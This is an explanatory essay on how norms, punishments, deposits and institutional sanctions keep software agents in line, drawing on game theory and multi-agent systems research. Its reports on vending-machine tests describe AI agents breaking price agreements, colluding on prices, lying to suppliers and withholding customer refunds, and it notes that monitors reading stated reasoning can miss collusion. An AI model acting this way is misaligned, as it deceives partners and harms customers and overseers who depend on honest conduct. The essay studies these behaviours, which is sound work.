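# Punishment and Sanctions as a Way of Sustaining Ethical Behaviour among Software Agents

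## Norms, violations and sanctions among software agents

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation. Such agents now set prices, post advertisements and negotiate with suppliers, often alongside other agents. When many agents share a market or network, each can gain by breaking rules that benefit them all. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have worked on two ways to enforce such rules. One is to build the system so that no agent can break them, and the other is to leave violations possible but penalise them. The second approach borrows from human law and custom, and it may not work on programs, which do not fear punishment as people do and sometimes keep no record of past penalties.

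A July 2026 test of software agents involved a norm, a violation and a request for a sanction. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave three agents a vending machine each on the same simulated street and told them to earn more than their rivals over a simulated year. All three were LLM agents, meaning a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) made their decisions. The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each agent bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Dmytro Sizov (2026) describes what followed in the Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus sent Sol an angry email but declined to report it,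 reasoning that undercutting was competition, not fraud. Then Opus matched the $2.14 price, and Sol wrote to the agents' "management" asking for a fine or disqualification. Management gave every message the same reply, that the report might or might not lead to action, and never intervened.

In the field's terms, Andon Labs was the operator, the organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it. The price floor was a norm, a shared rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action under stated conditions. Selling at $2.14 was a violation. A sanction is any response that the rules attach to a violation, from a warning to exclusion, and a punishment is a sanction that leaves the violator worse off, such as the fine that Sol wanted for Opus. The street lacked a working monitor, the part of a system that decides from observed actions whether an agent has violated a norm, so nobody judged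 the complaints.

The agents behaved much as expected under those conditions, though they differed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. In one run, Opus 5 left customers' refund emails unanswered, reasoning that this saved money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. An omission can also be a violation. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so withholding refunds was not necessary to win.

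A monitor can be wrong about whether an agent violated a norm. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, define the ideal monitor as a function that takes the record of an agent's actions and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Nobody has that function for a norm such as "do not post deceptive product claims", so they use a language model instead. The model reads an agent's last three rounds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 counts as a violation. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89% of agents, and its errors tended to be missed violations. The opposite error is a false positive, in which a monitor finds a violation by an agent that complied.

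### The public goods game

Economists model the conflict between private gain and common benefit with the public goods game. Four agents each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each agent, whoever contributed it. An agent that contributes c tokens therefore ends with 20 − c + 0.4 × (the contributions of all four).

An agent gets 1 from a token it keeps but only 0.4 from a token it puts in the pot, so it gains 0.6 by withholding one. The other three agents lose 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, which leaves the group 0.6 worse off. These amounts are the same whatever the others do, so a purely self-interested agent playing a single round withholds everything.

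| Contributions | Result for each agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | 128 |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 for each contributor, 44 for the free rider | 116 |
| Nobody gives anything | 20 | 80 |

This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated. With four players, the dilemma exists only while the return per token is between 0.25 and 1. At 0.2 the group would get back less than it contributed, and at 1.1 even a selfish agent would contribute unprompted. A guaranteed fine of more than 0.6 for each withheld token would also make contributing the better choice for a selfish agent, but real monitors do not catch every violation, and somebody has to bear the cost of fining. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests whether LLM agents in a simulated market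 will pay to punish defectors or leave the expense to others.

The vending machine case had the same structure but different numbers. A bottle priced at $2.15 left a margin of 65 cents. Sol cut its price by one cent and took its rival's customers.

### Making a violation impossible, or answering it

A designer could get all 80 tokens into the pot by writing the game so that agents cannot withhold any. The technical literature calls this kind of prevention regimentation. In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) trace the term to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot in 1993. Either the system intercepts an agent's messages, as a sales platform would if it refused to post any price under $2.15, or the designer controls the agent's internal states so that it never forms the forbidden intention.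 Nardin and colleagues object that interception overrides the agent's autonomy and that controlling internal states is incompatible with a population of agents of different makes. The second objection seems more practical, since an open market includes programs that its designer did not write.

Prevention also has an inherent limit. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that when a norm concerns a physical state, a system can block a non-compliant command but cannot rule out a non-compliant state. A building controller can refuse every order to heat a room above 26 degrees, but the room can still exceed that temperature on a hot afternoon.

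A sanctioning norm leaves a forbidden action available but changes its consequences. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (2025) expresses such a norm as a condition, a set of joint actions, and a set of sanctions. In its example, two agents each choose action a or b, the condition always holds, and a sanction applies when their choices differ. The sanction makes the fact "fine" true in the resulting state and changes nothing else. Such a norm can work by deterrence, in which the prospect of a sanction discourages a violation. Deterrence presupposes an agent that looks ahead, or at least learns from what happened last time.

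Someone also has to carry out the sanction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in a programming language for norms. An agent named alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails, and is not in an emergency, the system creates a fine of 20. A second norm multiplies the fine by ten and gives another agent, bob, two seconds to collect the 200. If bob fails to collect it, his sanction is removal from the system. The rule about bob is a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. No third norm obliges anyone to remove bob. Any scheme of this kind has to end somewhere, usually at a component that cannot choose whether to enforce the sanction.

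Suspension falls between prevention and punishment. Like a fine, it follows a violation, but while it lasts the agent cannot commit further violations of the same kind. Nardin and colleagues call this incapacitation and distinguish it from regimentation because it is limited in time.

### Kinds of sanction

Nardin and colleagues developed their classification around an imaginary energy market, with a regulator overseeing it and brokers who buy and resell power. A broker pays households with solar panels $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they deliver at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, and $0.02 otherwise. Three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, go on holiday and pledge 350 kilowatt-hours each, for a total of 1,050 kilowatt-hours and $52.50. But Mary has neglected to maintain her panel, and it breaks down. If she delivers nothing, the remaining 700 kilowatt-hours earn $14, and John and Joseph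 each get $7 instead of the $17.50 they expected.

Sanctions against software agents differ in who applies them and what they affect. Peer sanctions are applied by other agents in the same society, and institutional sanctions by a designated authority such as a platform, a regulator or a court. Either kind can affect an agent's resources, reputation or access to the market. Most of the examples below come from the energy market. The example on public status comes from *Institutional AI* (2026), which simulates a market where each firm's notice from the regulator also shows its competitors' standing.

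| Applied by | Resources | Reputation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | John and Joseph claim compensation from Mary | They tell others that Mary is an unreliable partner | Unhappy customers leave a broker for a competitor |
| An institution | The regulator fines the energy provider 1 to 5% of its monthly profit | The regulator shows a firm's penalised status to its rivals | The regulator bars a broker from new contracts for up to 30 days |

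A fine takes effect directly and immediately, while damage to reputation works through the later decisions of third parties and so depends on their having accurate information. A single case can also involve both institutions and peers. In medieval Iceland, an example in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), central courts determined guilt, but enforcement of their judgments was decentralised.

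An agent can sanction itself, as Mary does in the energy market when she blames herself. It is harder to say what this means for software. Yan and colleagues list self-enforcement as a third approach, beside the institutional and the social, and describe agents whose code ranks obligations above desires. Such agents always choose the action that fulfils the obligation, so they never commit a violation for which they might reproach themselves. In practice, then, self-enforcement in software often means that the agent's own code prevents violations.

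Two more of Nardin and colleagues' six dimensions are polarity and whether the target notices the sanction. On polarity, they count rewards for compliance as sanctions too, while computing researchers mostly use the word only for penalties. Noticing matters because an agent that cannot connect a loss with the act that caused it has no reason to change that act. If John quietly trusts Mary less, for example, she loses business without learning why. The firms in *Institutional AI*, by contrast, are told about their penalties. One penalised firm's notice listed the kinds of conduct under watch, a penalty rate of 100% of profits, $3,028.20 in penalties so far, and the two more clean rounds needed for relief.

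The classification also allows agents to choose not to punish a violation. John, who has had good dealings with Mary before, forgives her, while Joseph, who has had none, warns others about her. Nardin and colleagues require that agents have this choice, and criticise earlier systems that attached one fixed penalty to each norm.

The sanctions discussed so far apply to the agent, but a software agent also has an operator who can correct its behaviour. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain jointly, assumes that agents may keep no memory between sessions and lose little from a bad reputation, so deterrence alone is not enough. At the higher levels of sanction, the system notifies the operator, who can pause, repair and restart the agent. An agent that is merely broken goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight but the episode does not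 count as an offence. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply.

### What "ethical behaviour" means here

In this literature, an agent behaves ethically when it follows its society's shared norms. Ye and Steinhardt, for instance, call agents good if they comply with the norms and bad if they do not. An agent can be good in this sense without understanding why a norm exists or caring about anyone it protects. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers an account of compliance that does not require such understanding. On this account, an agent continues patterns, and remembering that somebody disapproved of an action makes it less likely to take similar actions. Sanctions therefore also affect agents other than the one sanctioned, because everyone who hears of the disapproval learns what the norm is.

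Corporations are a useful comparison. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) notes that they tend to comply only as far as enforcement reaches, and that societies have responded by creating compliance departments independent of the profit motive rather than trying to "retrain souls". Researchers also recognise a stronger kind of compliance, in which an agent has internalised a norm and keeps to it without sanctions. This is still a fact about the agent's conduct, and could in principle be tested by removing the sanctions.

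The vending-machine tests show why it is safer to judge agents by their conduct. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway. Its successor, Opus 5.5, improved on that norm but not on others. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but lied to suppliers and refused customers their refunds. Agents can also violate a norm without planning to. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to coordinate. In another experiment it covers, the model whose stated reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices too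 high, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the collusion.

Sol's $2.14 price violated the three sellers' agreement, but it gave buyers a cheaper drink, and under antitrust law the offence would have been the agreement itself. An effective punishment for undercutting would have sustained cooperation among the agents at the expense of every customer. Sanctions can hold agents to a norm, but the people who write the norms have to decide separately whether a norm deserves to be enforced.

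### From social laws to language models

The field began by trying to prevent violations. In 1992 Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws, restrictions that a designer works out in advance and builds into every agent, much like traffic rules for robots. A year later, Jones and Sergot's distinction allowed for agents that break rules and systems that respond. Around 2001 Marc Esteva and colleagues developed electronic institutions, in which a machine-readable description sets out roles and norms, and software placed between the agents and the market admits participants and applies sanctions. In 2012 Jeremy Pitt and colleagues took the principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had found in communities that manage shared resources well and expressed them as logical rules. Later work studied agents that learn by trial and error. In *A learning agent that acquires social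 norms from public sanctions* (2021), agents in a simulated world show disapproval by firing a beam that takes reward away from its target, and approval by not firing when they could. With LLM agents, a norm that once needed a formal language can be written as a sentence in the agent's instructions, which makes norms easier to state and probably harder to check. In the 2026 version of *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno find surprisingly little of the older work in current systems of LLM agents.

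## Game theory: when a penalty makes compliance pay

A guaranteed fine of more than 0.6 tokens per token withheld is enough in the public goods game, but a monitor that catches only some violations leaves the agent with a gamble. Let g be the gain from a violation, L the loss that the sanction imposes, and p the probability that a given violation leads to the sanction. An agent that cares only about its average result complies when

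p × L ≥ g

This comparison comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. An offender who earns Y and is fined f with probability p expects p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes to Y − pf. Honest activity would bring Y − g, so offending stops paying once pf reaches g.

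Suppose an agent withholds all 20 of its tokens, which gains it 12. The fine is 15, and the monitor convicts in nine cases out of ten. The expected loss is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, so the agent does better to contribute. Now suppose that half of all violations are never reported to the monitor. The probability of a fine falls to 0.45 and the expected loss to 6.75, so the agent gains 5.25 on average by withholding. The fine would have to rise to about 27 to deter it again.

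A fine that only takes back the gain therefore fails to deter if any violation goes undetected. Some fines are too small to deter even when every violation is detected. In the energy market of Nardin and colleagues, where fines are capped at 5% of monthly profit, a provider whose violation raised its profit from 100 to 110 would pay at most 5.50 and keep at least 4.50 of the gain.

Probability and severity are interchangeable in the formula, but they differ in cost. Becker adds up the harm from offences and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. Catching people takes police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody receives the money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines. A 1% chance of being fined 1,200 tokens deters them as well as the certainty of being fined 12.

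This does not carry over easily to software agents. An agent can lose only what it has, and the lone free rider in the public goods game ends the round with 44 tokens. If the fine cannot exceed 44, the probability of conviction must be at least 12/44, or about 27%. An agent that can come back under a new name has even less to lose, and rare, enormous fines would ruin any agent the monitor convicts by mistake. Agents' attitudes to risk also matter. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of punishment, which in this model means that the offenders liked risk. A software agent's attitude to risk depends on its code or training, so a designer would have to measure it before trading probability against severity.

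### Retaliation in repeated play

The deterrence condition applies no matter who imposes the loss. When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can do without an outside enforcer, because each can punish the other by no longer cooperating.

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting always earns more points. In repeated play, the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can also represent the probability that there will be a next round.

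Suppose both agents cooperate until one of them defects, after which they defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. The two options facing each agent are:

- keep cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ must be at least one half. Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so the lost cooperation deters defection in the same way as the fine. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. With the payoffs in that study, the threshold is 0.35.

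Mistaken observations raise the threshold. The simpler mistake is to miss a defection. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models two sellers who keep prices high by threatening permanent competition, and who notice a price cut with probability ρ. The threshold in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game then becomes 1/(1 + ρ), which is one half when every defection is noticed and two thirds when half are. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) derives a general condition of the same form and applies it to two settings, but has no measurements of the discount factor or the detection probability in either. Such measurements are probably also missing for most markets in which software agents trade.

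A false alarm does more damage, because it sets off the punishment when nobody has defected. If each round of cooperation has probability e of a false alarm, grim trigger works only when δ × (1 − e) is at least one half. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) finds the same multiplication in a related model, where partners restart their relationship after a mismatch and sometimes do so by mistake. With e = 0.1, the threshold for δ rises only to 0.56, but cooperation lasts ten rounds on average and never returns. For agents with δ = 0.9, error-free cooperation is worth 30 points and permanent defection is worth 10. Grim trigger with these false alarms is worth about 20.5, so the errors remove nearly half of the 20 points that cooperation adds.

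Agents can retaliate less harshly than this. For one discount factor, *Playing Against the Machine* describes an equilibrium strategy that cooperates with probability 10/17 after the opponent defects. A forgiving strategy loses less to mistakes, but it also weakens the threat of punishment.

Permanent retaliation has another weakness when agents lose points for the memory they use. A program that plays grim trigger needs two internal states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. As long as both agents cooperate, neither enters the second state, so an agent that loses points for each state does better to delete it. It then cannot retaliate, and its partner can defect without being punished. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) offers a remedy in which the agents defect for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperate, and start again if either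 departs from the sequence. Because play begins with defection, both agents need their punishment states. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the paper's formula allows cooperation as long as each state takes away no more than a third of a point per round. An operator that pays for every token in its agent's instructions has a similar reason to cut a rule that never applies.

Retaliation can also work among strangers if everyone sees the same record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents meet changing partners and take turns giving help, which lowers the giver's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b. If a single public defection makes every agent stop helping forever, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least c/b. However, one defector then ends cooperation for the whole population. In the public goods game, too, agents who respond to a free rider by withholding their own tokens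 hurt one another as much as they hurt the free rider.

The threat disappears if the agents know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, defection in the second-to-last round can't be punished either, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

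### Peer punishment and who pays for it

Agents can punish only the violator if the rules let them spend their own resources to reduce another agent's. Suppose that after each round of the public goods game, any agent may buy punishment points. Each point costs the buyer 1 token and takes 3 from the target. An agent that withheld 20 tokens gained 12, so four points cancel the gain. They reduce its total from 44 tokens to 32, which is what it would have had if all four agents had contributed. A fifth point would leave it worse off than that.

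Each of the three contributors has 24 tokens after the free rider's violation, and if one of them buys all four punishment points, it ends with 20. The group's total falls from 116 to 100, compared with 128 under full cooperation. If the punished agent contributes in the next round, every contributor gets 8 more tokens than before, so even a selfish agent might think it worth spending 4 tokens to punish. But the other two contributors also get the extra 8 tokens without paying anything. Each of the three therefore prefers that one of the others punish, and in a last round none of them has a selfish reason to do so.

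Second-order free riders cooperate but do not punish, so they benefit from the cooperation that punishment sustains while leaving the burden of punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as suppliers of a public good, whom these free riders can exploit. Punishment therefore creates a second dilemma, about contributing to enforcement, on top of the original one about contributing to the pot.

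A metanorm addresses this by making failure to punish a violation too. Robert Axelrod simulated such a rule in 1986. To make an agent willing to spend 4 tokens on punishment, the others must threaten it with a loss of at least 4 for refusing. If each token spent still takes three from the target, imposing that loss costs them 4/3 tokens, and making someone willing to spend the 4/3 requires a threat that costs 4/9 to carry out. Each cost is a third of the one before but never reaches zero, so a purely selfish agent still has a reason to refuse at every level.

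Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues point to a further difficulty with metanorms in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2011). When everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish, so an agent that would refuse to punish looks the same as one that would punish. The number of non-punishers can then grow by chance until violations become advantageous again.

An alternative is a punishment fund that agents pay into before the game begins, like contributions to a police force. The fund fines free riders in proportion to the number of agents who paid. It can also fine agents that have not paid, because they are visible at once, even if there have been no violations.

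Sigmund and colleagues compared the fund with peer punishment in a simulated population of 100. Groups of five played a public goods game, and players could stay out of it for a fixed income of 1. If everyone cooperated, each player earned 2, minus 0.7 for those who contributed to the fund. Players tended to copy whoever had earned more. They did not plan ahead or care about fairness, so the model is relevant to simple learning programs as well as to people. The table gives the share of the population that punishes in the long run, calculated from the formulas assuming that players always copy the more successful and rarely experiment.

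| Are those who do not punish fined as well? | Only peer punishment available | Only the fund available | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 94% | 14% | 95% peer punishers |
| Yes | 94% | 100% | 100% fund payers |

The fund beats peer punishment only if it also fines those who do not pay into it. Even when nobody violates a norm, payers earn 1.3, less than the 2 that peer punishers earn in a fully cooperative group. In the simulations, peer punishment also collapses from time to time and has to re-establish itself, whereas the fund is very stable once in place.

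Both results depend on letting players stay out. When everyone had to take part, free riders took over the population under either system. When players can leave, most do once free riders dominate, because those who stay out earn more. A few cooperators can then form a profitable group, and punishers can establish themselves in it. Operators often assign agents to a task they cannot leave, and in that case the model predicts that free riders will take over. The model omits punishment of contributors, repeated encounters and who supervises the fund.

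### Deposits and agreed compensation

A punishment fund still imposes its rules on every player. Agents can instead agree before play on what a violator will owe, and refuse to deal with anyone who does not accept those terms.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models this in a prisoner's dilemma that each pair plays once. A proposer gives up a little of its payoff to arrange a deal under which both will cooperate and a defector will compensate the other. If the partner refuses, they do not play and both get nothing. Proposers have to survive against plain defectors, who refuse every deal, and fake committers, who accept and then defect. They also compete with agents who cooperate when someone else proposes a deal but avoid that loss by never proposing one, which is another case of second-order free riding.

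Proposers come to dominate the population if the compensation is high enough and the cost of arranging the deal is low enough. The compensation must roughly cover the arrangement cost plus the cost of cooperating, or fake committers profit. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, the proposer can bear an arrangement cost of up to 2/3. Above that, those who wait for others to propose take over. Proposers who insist on splitting the arrangement cost can sustain cooperation when it is as high as 2.

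In the same model, Han and colleagues compared agreements with costly punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to penalise a defector without any prior deal. When the arrangement cost was low, agreements produced high cooperation with a compensation of 4, the value in their main example. Punishment at an equally low cost had to inflict a loss of about 14 to do as well. When the cost was high, punishment did better because it also hits the agents who exploit proposers. Agreements also protect innocent outsiders from penalties, since only an agent that has accepted a deal can owe anything.

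The deterrence condition still applies to agreements. If a fake committer pays its compensation only half of the time, a promised 4 is worth 2 on average, and Han and colleagues note that this lower figure must meet the condition. Free riders, who accept deals without proposing any, are not always harmful. According to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, proposers who cannot tell in advance who will accept a deal need free riders as allies against defectors. In repeated games with mistakes, however, free riders can take over the population if an apology for breaking a deal costs too little.

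With agreed compensation, the injured agent has to collect what it is owed, whereas a deposit is already held by a third party. This can sustain cooperation even when the agents know which round is the last. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which, each round, the agents act, see what the others did, and then choose whether to pay a set sum to a neutral intermediary. At the end, the intermediary returns the money to everyone except the first agent to deviate. Failing to pay also counts as a deviation, and after any deviation the others stop cooperating.

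In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent gains 2 points by defecting in the last round, so its deposit must be at least 2 by then. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that this minimum, which equals the gain from defecting in the last round, does not depend on the number of rounds or the discount factor. In earlier rounds the deposit can be smaller, because the prospect of further cooperation also discourages defection. For most of the prisoner's dilemmas they took from the literature, two or three rounds are enough to build up the deposit. If the agents cooperate throughout, they get their deposits back and lose only the use of the money in the meantime. Paying later reduces that loss.

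Agents with a discount factor below one half would not cooperate in an endless version of this game, and deposits do not change that. The scheme also needs an intermediary to hold the money and to observe every action as accurately as any other enforcer would have to. The agents need not make a binding promise, but the intermediary must commit to the refund rule.

A deposit can also enforce the duty to punish. In the example by Yan and colleagues, bob could lose a deposit for failing to collect the fine. This would uphold the metanorm without requiring another agent to pay for punishing bob.

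### Punishment can sustain almost any norm

None of these conditions depends on whether the norm benefits the group. The deterrence condition compares only the violator's gain and loss. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) analyses a strategy that follows a norm, punishes those who break it and punishes those who fail to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, a population of such agents is stable, because any single agent that stops complying or stops punishing does worse than the rest. This holds for any behaviour that is costly to the individual, whether or not it helps the group.

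Punishment can also sustain contributions that make the whole group poorer. In the public goods game, this can happen if each token in the pot returns 0.2 tokens to each of the four agents instead of 0.4. If everyone contributes 20, everyone ends with 16, which is less than the 20 they would have had by contributing nothing. An agent gains 16 by withholding its 20, but six punishment points take away 18, so an agent that expects them will contribute.

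Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) ran this game with people in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*. Participants contributed an average of 3.4 units per round when they could punish one another and 0.7 when they could not. Those with the power to punish earned 10.8 units less over the experiment than those without it, not counting what they spent on punishing. At a return of 0.25, where contributions neither help nor harm the group, average contributions were 5.6 units with punishment and 1.6 without it. High contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it, as in experiments where contributing is useful.

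Contributions stayed well below the maximum, so punishment pushed people towards the wasteful norm without fully establishing it. In a follow-up, more than half of new participants rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although doing so was best for the group. Among those shown records of earlier games with punishment, participants who saw more punishment condemned non-contributors more strongly. Abbink and colleagues take this as a sign that punishment stabilises people's belief in the norm as well as their compliance with it.

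Replacing penalties with rewards does not avoid the problem. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* that wasteful contributions rose when participants could reward each other. Repeated games allow a similarly wide range of outcomes even without fines. Rasmusen (1992) shows that equilibrium reasoning rules out almost no observable behaviour over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game.

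If agents can punish only by withdrawing cooperation, which returns everyone to mutual defection, an agent will not accept an arrangement that leaves it worse off than mutual defection. A fine can keep it in such an arrangement, as in the example where everyone ends with 16 tokens instead of 20. Designers who let agents fine one another therefore widen the range of harmful norms that the agents can enforce against themselves.

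Boyd and Richerson's result shows that punishment cannot select good norms, not that it favours bad ones. Punishment can therefore sustain ethical behaviour, according to the theory, if the norm in force is a good one and detection and penalties are sufficient. Some of the arrangements above do restrict the choice of norm. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, agents who stay out of the game get a payoff of 1, so a regime that gives its members less will lose them. In the model of Han and colleagues, agents owe compensation only if they have accepted the deal. Both restrictions protect the agents that take part, but not anyone outside the agreement, such as the customers in the vending-machine test.

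## How built systems block, detect and sanction violations

The deterrence condition takes the probability of a sanction and the size of the loss as given. In a working system, the designer has to produce both by writing the norm in a form that software can check, arranging for the agents to be monitored, and attaching a response to each violation.

### One rule from text to sanction

Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, take an example from the regulations on organ transplants. An allocator, the agent that matches organs to patients, must not assign an organ before checking that it is compatible with the recipient. The machine-readable version of this rule has five parts.

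| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm condition | The allocator may not assign the organ if it has not checked compatibility |
| Violation condition | The assignment has taken place and the check has not |
| Detection | An alarm goes off when an assignment starts, and the system looks for a completed check |
| Sanction | The system informs the board |
| Repairs | The system stops the assignment, logs the incident, waits for the check and then resumes |

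Suppose an allocator starts to assign a heart without doing the compatibility check. Examining every action of every agent would overload the enforcing agents, so they put "assign" on a list of actions to watch, and the platform alerts them when an agent starts one. The enforcing agent looks for a compatibility check and finds none. It informs the board, halts the assignment and logs the incident. The assignment resumes once the allocator has done the check. Formally, the violation is a completed assignment, but the platform sends the alert at the start so that there is time to intervene. The repair probably helps the patient more than the sanction does, although the deterrence condition does not include it.

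Another rule in the same paper requires the allocator to assign a heart within six hours of its removal from the donor. The allocator breaks this rule by failing to act, which leaves no action for the platform to detect, so the platform needs a clock that alerts the enforcing agent when the time is up.

The transplant rule includes no test of whether informing the board makes allocators more careful, whereas the process model of Nardin and colleagues includes a step for checking whether sanctions work. As Yan and colleagues describe the model, a detector notices actions that the norms cover, an evaluator judges them and chooses a sanction, and an executor applies it. A controller then monitors whether the sanction worked, and a legislator changes the norms or sanctions if it did not. The evaluator also consults a record of past sanctions and their effects, so it can treat a fifth lapse differently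 from a first.

### Blocking messages and actions

Electronic institutions avoid most of the cycle of detecting and sanctioning violations by blocking forbidden messages. In ISLANDER, a language for specifying these institutions, the designer divides the institution into scenes, such as a round of an auction, and lists which messages can follow which. On AMELI, the platform that runs these specifications, each outside agent has a governor, a program that passes on its messages and discards any that the specification does not allow. If a buyer bids after the round has closed, the governor discards the bid before it reaches the auction, so there is no violation to detect.

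Duties are harder to enforce by blocking messages. A governor also tracks what its agent owes, such as payment for a winning bid, but it cannot make the agent pay by discarding messages. Bench-Capon points out in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* that imposing an obligation by prevention means removing every alternative, so an agent with five possible actions would lose four.

The main argument for prevention is certainty. In Bench-Capon's example, two trains run in opposite directions around a circular track and share a narrow tunnel. The eastbound train may enter only when the westbound train is away from the tunnel, and neither may stop inside. The designer deletes all other moves from a model of the system. A model checker, a program that examines every state the system can reach, can then verify that none is a crash. A fine cannot guarantee this, and no fine would make up for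 a crash. Prevention also avoids second-order free riding, because no agent has to take on the burden of punishing others.

But the tunnel rule also blocks many harmless moves. Entering the tunnel usually causes no crash, and the rule forbids it only because the eastbound train cannot predict what the westbound train will do. If the track is long and the westbound train is out of sight, the eastbound train may wait a long time unnecessarily.

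Prevention can also cause more trouble than the violations it stops. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, imagine a postal service whose couriers must wait while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms the contents are intact. Nobody could deliver a damaged parcel, but every delivery would be slow and every addressee would have to be at home.

Justified exceptions are a further difficulty. Designers can write foreseen exceptions into the system. For example, Dutch rules on police registers require the system to log automated retrievals of data, but a later paragraph exempts data from a link between registers that already has its own report. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues merge the two paragraphs into one condition, but this makes it hard to tell which part of the code to change when the law changes, so they also propose storing each exception separately and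 letting software do the merging. Neither method handles unforeseen exceptions. Bench-Capon argues that making a forbidden action impossible is usually undesirable, because an agent sometimes has an overriding reason to violate the norm.

Code cannot always decide whether a rule has been broken. A police officer should not hold more sensitive information than an investigation needs, but deciding when the officer has too much takes judgement. Software cannot apply even a plain ban on misusing "personal data" until somebody defines the term.

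Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, object that constraining behaviour severely limits agents' autonomy. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a chess program that accepts only legal moves. Under a referee who catches every illegal move, a player could still make one to distract the opponent, and accept the penalty. This is a weak reason to allow illegal moves. They argue more convincingly that if players can cheat, a clean record can earn them entry to tournaments. If an agent cannot violate a norm, others cannot tell from its compliance how it would behave if it could.

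Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to prevent violations of a few norms and sanction violations of the rest. Prevention seems best suited to norms that software can check completely and that no agent ever has a good reason to break.

### Sanctioning after the fact

A norm that relies on sanctions needs other norms to support it. Grossi and colleagues give an example based on Spanish transplant policy. The main norm forbids the transplant organisation to use racial data when allocating organs. A check norm requires inspectors to carry out random checks every two months, and a reaction norm requires a fine for the hospital if they find a violation. In general, for a set of norms S:

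Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S))

Regiment(S) contains the norms that the system makes impossible to violate. Enforce adds check norms and reaction norms for the rest. These added norms must also be implemented, since an inspector can skip a check. Unless the chain of enforcement ends at a component that cannot break its norms, the designer has to leave violations at the last level unpunished.

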